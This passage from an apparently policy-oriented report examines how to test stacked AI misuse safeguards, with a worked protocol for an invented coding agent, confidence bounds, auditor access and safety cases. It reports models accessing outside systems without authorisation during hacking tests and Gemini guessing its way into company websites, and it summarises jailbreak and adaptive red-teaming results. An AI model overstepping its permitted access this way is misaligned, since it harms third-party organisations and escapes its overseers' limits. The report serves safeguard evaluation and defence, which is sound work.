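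No published study appears to compare the failure rate predicted for a stack before release with the rate observed in production. Clymer and colleagues explain how to make and update such a prediction, but they do not check one against real misuse. Government tests measure effort before and after release, and incident reports describe individual failures but do not include the number of opportunities for failure.

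Undetected failures are the main obstacle to checking a pre-release prediction against results after release. Suppose a developer predicts 50 harmful answers per million conversations, and its monitors find 20 per million after release. If the monitors detect only a quarter of harmful answers, the true rate is 80 per million, so the stack is less safe than predicted even though it appears safer. Reading random conversations would be a poor way to find the other 60, because a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain fewer than one harmful answer on average. Planting attacks in live traffic and counting how many the monitors catch would take less work, but would measure detection only for attacks the testers already know.

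A review of past incidents can easily miss one, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model might have had internet access during a hacking test, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic found that case in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four cases and no others as severe.

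The second search is much better evidence than the first, but finding four known cases is a small test of its sensitivity, because a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

Users also change after release. OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A prediction based on the previous year's conversations would have given sycophancy too little weight. Attackers change faster, because a single published jailbreak can change every attacker's success rate overnight. If the observed failure rate differs from the prediction, the developer has to work out whether the original estimate was wrong or the traffic has changed. Rerunning the pre-release test on the current stack would help distinguish between these explanations.

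Finally, companies and testers choose what to disclose, often for good reasons. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, and some details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. UK AISI does not name many of the systems it tests. As a result, outsiders can't check how severe a case was or compare developers. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight group Transluce, who welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. The site also reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Counts of published incidents are therefore a poor way to rank companies, since a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and reports what it finds will look worse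 than one that does neither.

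## What auditors need and how results should support a decision

Nobody can run every test that the earlier experiments suggest. A developer has to divide a limited number of runs among components, combinations and the whole stack, then decide whether the results justify a release. An outside auditor has to make the same decisions with less access.

### A protocol for a limited budget

Suppose a company sells a coding agent to IT administrators. The agent's four safeguards are refusal training, an input classifier, an output classifier, and tool permissions that limit which machines it can reach. The company has a budget of 20,000 runs. Each run is one attack attempt or one legitimate task, including grading. All figures in this example are invented.

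| Step | Configurations | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix and record the stack version | 1 | 100 |
| 2. State the threat and the harm limit | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Score the undefended model | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4a. Screen combinations | 7 | 2,800 |
| 4b. Screen again after a repair | 4 | 1,600 |
| 5. Ablate | 5 | 4,000 |
| 6. Test the whole stack | 1 | 9,000 |
| 7. Repeat after a defined change | 1 | 1,500 |
| Total | | 20,000 |

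The company first records everything that affects an answer: the exact weights after quantisation, the system prompt, each classifier's version and threshold, the order of the safeguards, the tool permissions, and what happens when a safeguard times out. It then checks that all four safeguards are connected by sending 100 inputs, each of which should trigger a particular safeguard. If it sells the agent on several platforms, it needs a record for each. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) recommends reporting on each major deployment configuration separately.

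In step 2, the company describes an attacker whom testers can imitate. Clymer and colleagues, for example, specify a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over testing against abstract ethical principles. Here the attacker is an outsider with a paid account who wants to break into other people's servers. The company sets three limits before it sees any results:

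- It must be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 1,000 known attacks succeed.
- Skilled testers who adapt to the stack must reach no more than 5 of 50 harmful goals, with 100 attempts at each.
- The agent must complete at least 80% of legitimate tasks.

Step 3 sets a baseline by testing a version of the model without refusal training and with the other safeguards off. Of 500 attacks, 60% succeed, and the agent completes 90% of 500 legitimate tasks. Without this baseline, a low attack success rate for the full stack might only mean that the attacks were weak.

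Four on/off safeguards form 16 configurations. The company screens the six pairs and the full stack, running 200 attacks and 200 legitimate tasks on each. These seven configurations and the undefended model form a covering array, which includes every combination of settings for any three safeguards. The agent completes only 70% of tasks with refusal training and the output classifier, but at least 84% with every other pair. Each of these two safeguards also appears in two of the better pairs, so their separate effects can't explain the 20-point loss. The transcripts show that refusal training has taught the model to add warnings about break-ins, which the classifier misclassifies as harmful. The company retrains the classifier, records a new stack version, and reruns the four screened configurations that include the classifier.

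For the ablation, an adaptive attacker starts a new search for attacks on each configuration: the full stack and four versions that each lack one safeguard. The attacker makes 20 attempts at each of 30 goals per configuration, and each configuration is also tested on 200 legitimate tasks.

| Configuration | Goals reached, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Full stack | 3 |
| Without the input classifier | 4 |
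| Without refusal training | 5 |
| Without tool permissions | 11 |
| Without the output classifier | 14 |

The output classifier and the tool permissions clearly matter. Differences of one or two goals could be luck, so these results don't show that the company can drop either of the other safeguards. The company never tests the four configurations with a single safeguard. The teams that built the safeguards probably already have component scores for those.

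The end-to-end test uses 3,000 known attacks chosen at random from a large collection, 5,000 adaptive attempts and 1,000 legitimate tasks. The product logs account bans but doesn't enforce them, so the testers can continue. No known attack succeeds, and the agent completes 84% of the legitimate tasks. But the adaptive testers reach 6 of the 50 goals, one more than the limit. A company that had tested only known attacks would have released the product.

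The company uses its last 1,500 runs for one repeat, with 1,000 saved attacks and 500 legitimate tasks. It lists the changes that require a repeat, such as new weights, a new threshold, a new tool or a published jailbreak for a similar product. Because the attacks are saved ones, a repeat can reveal a broken safeguard but can't find a new attack. The company would need another 5,000 adaptive attempts to check the repaired stack against the limit the stack failed, but it has no runs left. It should have reserved runs for retesting after a failure, perhaps by using fewer legitimate tasks in the early steps.

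### What zero successes can show

Let *p* be the true success rate of a type of attack. The probability of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials with no successes | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
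|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The company's 3,000 trials without a successful attack therefore just meet its first limit. If people send 10,000 such attacks a day, that result is still compatible with ten successes a day. One success in the 3,000 trials would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

The trials must also be independent. If testers reword 50 attacks 60 times each, they have 3,000 trials, but all the versions of an attack may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test has only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6%.

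A bound also applies only to the kind of attack testers sampled. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random variants and 500 expert-designed variants. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful goals in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
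|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, the experts' variants were about twelve times as likely to work as the random ones, so a bound from random attacks would be a poor guide to an expert's success rate. For the last two models, zero successes in 1,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of random variants that work. There were more than 100 million possible variants, so hundreds of thousands could still work. Timm and colleagues convert the zeros into a minimum estimated cost of finding a jailbreak, and don't claim that these models are secure. They excluded attacks that adapt to the target.

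Grading errors further weaken the evidence from finding no biology jailbreaks. Human reviewers found that the automatic grader had missed 21 of 61 successful biology attacks, or 34%. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score about 66% on average and usually fall short of the 75% cut-off. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't change the comparison between models, which is plausible given how large the differences are.

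Testers can correct the bound for such errors. If the grader detects a share *s* of successes, the bound becomes 3/(s·n). With *s* at 66%, 3,000 clean trials give about 0.15% instead of 0.1%, and the invented company would miss its first limit.

### What testers can claim after an adaptive attack

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker's attempts, because each attempt uses what the attacker learned from earlier ones, so the chance of success changes during the search. If attempt 3,001 succeeds, the attacker can send the same prompt again and may succeed nearly every time. A success rate below 0.1%, reported after 3,000 failures, would describe only the early part of the search.

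Whole searches can be independent if the teams don't share their findings. Suppose ten comparable teams each attack the stack for 40 hours and all fail. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the chance that another such team would succeed. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 teams, all of them failing, which few developers could afford.

A more useful claim states how much effort testers needed to get past the safeguards. The company could report that testers with stated skills and access reached 6 of 50 goals within 100 attempts each, and how many they had reached after 10 and 30 attempts. Clymer and colleagues plot how many harmful requests each tester fulfils against the hours spent. Readers can then judge whether the expected attacker would persist that long.

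### What each level of access can answer

An auditor can run only those parts of the protocol that the developer's access allows.

| Access | Questions the auditor can answer | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can an attacker beat the deployed stack? How many legitimate tasks does it complete? | Which safeguard blocked a request, and whether the stack changed during the test |
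| Safeguards that can be switched off | What does each safeguard contribute, and which ones interact? | Why a safeguard missed an attack, and how it performs on real traffic |
| Internal logs | Which safeguards fail on the same inputs? Did a flag reach a reviewer, and how quickly? | Attacks that no safeguard flagged, unless the auditor also sees unflagged conversations |
| Weights | Can fine-tuning remove the refusals? Do probes still work after an update? | Everything outside the model, including accounts, tools and reviewers |

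The access levels can't be ranked in a single order, because an auditor with only the weights has deep access to the model but can't test the stack, while an auditor with switches and logs can run most of the protocol without seeing any weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks access mainly by how much of the model evaluators can inspect. It classes the ability to disable classifiers, or to query a version without refusal training, as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs, and it classes viewing the classifiers' responses as grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, and notes that access of this kind is still highly limited and depends on the developer's discretion.

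Rate limits on public access can also prevent evaluators from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Public access is still useful because outsiders may notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor has complete visibility into a complex AI system.

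Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. An evaluator who can test classifiers separately learns how to get past them, and a leak would give attackers the same knowledge. A malicious evaluator could directly misuse a model that doesn't refuse requests. The probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its architecture, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Logs contain customers' conversations, so sharing them raises privacy concerns.

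Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. An interface can let evaluators work with a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Temporary accounts, records of everything the evaluator does, and on-site reading rooms limit leaks. A single liaison saves staff time. If a developer won't share its results, it can at least confirm whether they contradict the evaluator's. OpenAI gave METR this kind of assurance. For stack tests, a developer could also run the auditor's chosen inputs itself and return only the verdicts, though the auditor would have to trust that the developer ran the right version.

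Time can matter as much as access. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an auditor might complete a few attacks on the full stack but would struggle to repeat them for each ablation. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the auditor with results for an old version.

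### Turning results into a safety case

A developer can use a safety case to connect its test results to a release decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For the invented company, the objectives are the three limits, the evidence is the test results, and the scope is one recorded stack version facing one kind of attacker. The company can't complete its case because the adaptive test showed that the stack doesn't meet one of the objectives.

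Some safety cases don't depend on safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, from a control case, in which the developer argues that mitigations prevent it. An inability case requires testing the model at full strength, while a control case requires evidence about the stack.

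Clymer and colleagues divide their example control case into claims that an auditor can challenge one by one. One claim is that the safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for those in deployment. In their example, the only difference is that the developer repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours in deployment, while in the test it also repairs them after every three successful requests. Experts judge this acceptable because a novice would gain little from more than three answers a day. Other claims are that the testers are more competent than the expected attackers and that the harmful requests are representative.

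The developer tests account bans separately, so the safety case relies partly on a composition estimate, which combines results from separate tests. The outline doesn't state the assumption behind this estimate, that bans and the other safeguards work the same way together as they do separately. The time penalty for each simulated ban narrows the gap between separate and combined testing by giving testers a reason to avoid detection. A developer who combines separate tests should state this assumption so that an auditor can ask for evidence.

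*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because, unlike those in other industries, they seldom cover a system's whole life. The criticism applies less to Clymer and colleagues' misuse case, in which testing continues after release and the developer must respond within a month. It would apply fully to a developer who wrote a safety case once and didn't update it after changing a classifier.

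### What current guidance accepts as evidence

Most official guidance leaves developers free to choose between component tests and end-to-end tests.

| Source | Evidence on the whole stack | Component evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's principles | Accepted | Accepted |
| EU code of practice | Requires a comparison of risk with and without mitigations, but no particular end-to-end test | Accepted where it suits the risk decision |
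| Clymer and colleagues' example | Tests most safeguards together | Tests bans separately and adds the result |
| GovAI's proposal | Recommends results for each deployment and outlines a full-stack framework | Recommends shared benchmarks as well |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the planned safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is sufficient. The evidence can include attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components". The institute also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence.

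The EU code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories commit to testing their safety mitigations under attack, and to testing them more thoroughly the more their risk decision depends on them. They must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the model at its full capability, and test the model with tools like those it will have in use.

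To make that comparison, a developer needs some estimate of the safeguards' combined effect. But the chapter by Samwald and colleagues covers models, not AI systems, although developers are expected to consider the surrounding software where they can foresee it. A composition estimate might therefore be enough. Two other requirements would help an auditor examine such an estimate. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as the list of changes in step 7.

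The code also gives outside evaluators some protection. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards. Twelve companies had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and every policy in METR's first review, in August 2024, used capability thresholds. These thresholds specify when a model needs stronger protection, but not whether the evidence for that protection must come from the assembled stack. This gap matters more as laws begin to rely on the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier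 Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, finds that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies accountable.

GovAI finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. It also finds that current evaluations mostly cover the model's own safeguards and leave out other parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes combining results from the whole stack into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A single level would be easy to compare across companies, but it could hide a weak safeguard, just as an average does. Auditors would therefore still need the results for each safeguard.

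### The dispute over cost

The practical case for component testing is strong. Full-stack tests are slow, and a new threshold or model can make their results obsolete within weeks. The tests may also detect a failure without locating it, or miss a fault entirely, as happened when classifiers concealed weak refusals in an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) calls testing all safeguards at once "often practically challenging" and recommends combining results from separate tests.

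Relying on component tests can lead to the wrong decision. The seven-safeguard stack on Vicuna refused 23 harmless requests that every safeguard had allowed on its own, and no amount of component testing would have revealed those refusals. In the invented example, the teams that built refusal training and the output classifier could both have reported good scores even though the two together lowered benign completion by 20 points.

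The invented company can check a retrained output classifier on 1,000 saved answers without running the main model, but its end-to-end test takes 9,000 runs and the short repeat takes 1,500. Doing the short repeat every month would take 18,000 runs a year, almost as many as the original programme.

Testing in stages can reduce the number of runs needed. Timm and colleagues first tried all 1,500 variants on 8 goals in each field, and continued only where a variant succeeded on at least half. They tested the survivors on 24 goals and then 72. On four models, the first stage took 240,000 runs, compared with 2.16 million for testing every variant on the full set. Some good attacks will fail the first stage by chance. An attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of failing it, if its successes are independent and the grader makes no mistakes. UK AISI has also released optstop, a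 tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough and continues where they remain uncertain.

Developers can therefore run component tests after every change, a short full-stack test before every release, and the whole protocol after a major change to the model, the tools or the expected attackers. How often they need end-to-end tests depends on how often a composition estimate would have led to a different decision. They can find out by recording the estimate before each end-to-end test. If the estimate and the result fall on the same side of the harm limit through several versions, they have some reason to test the whole stack less often. If the estimate is within the limit but the end-to-end result exceeds it, they should stop using the estimate to approve releases.
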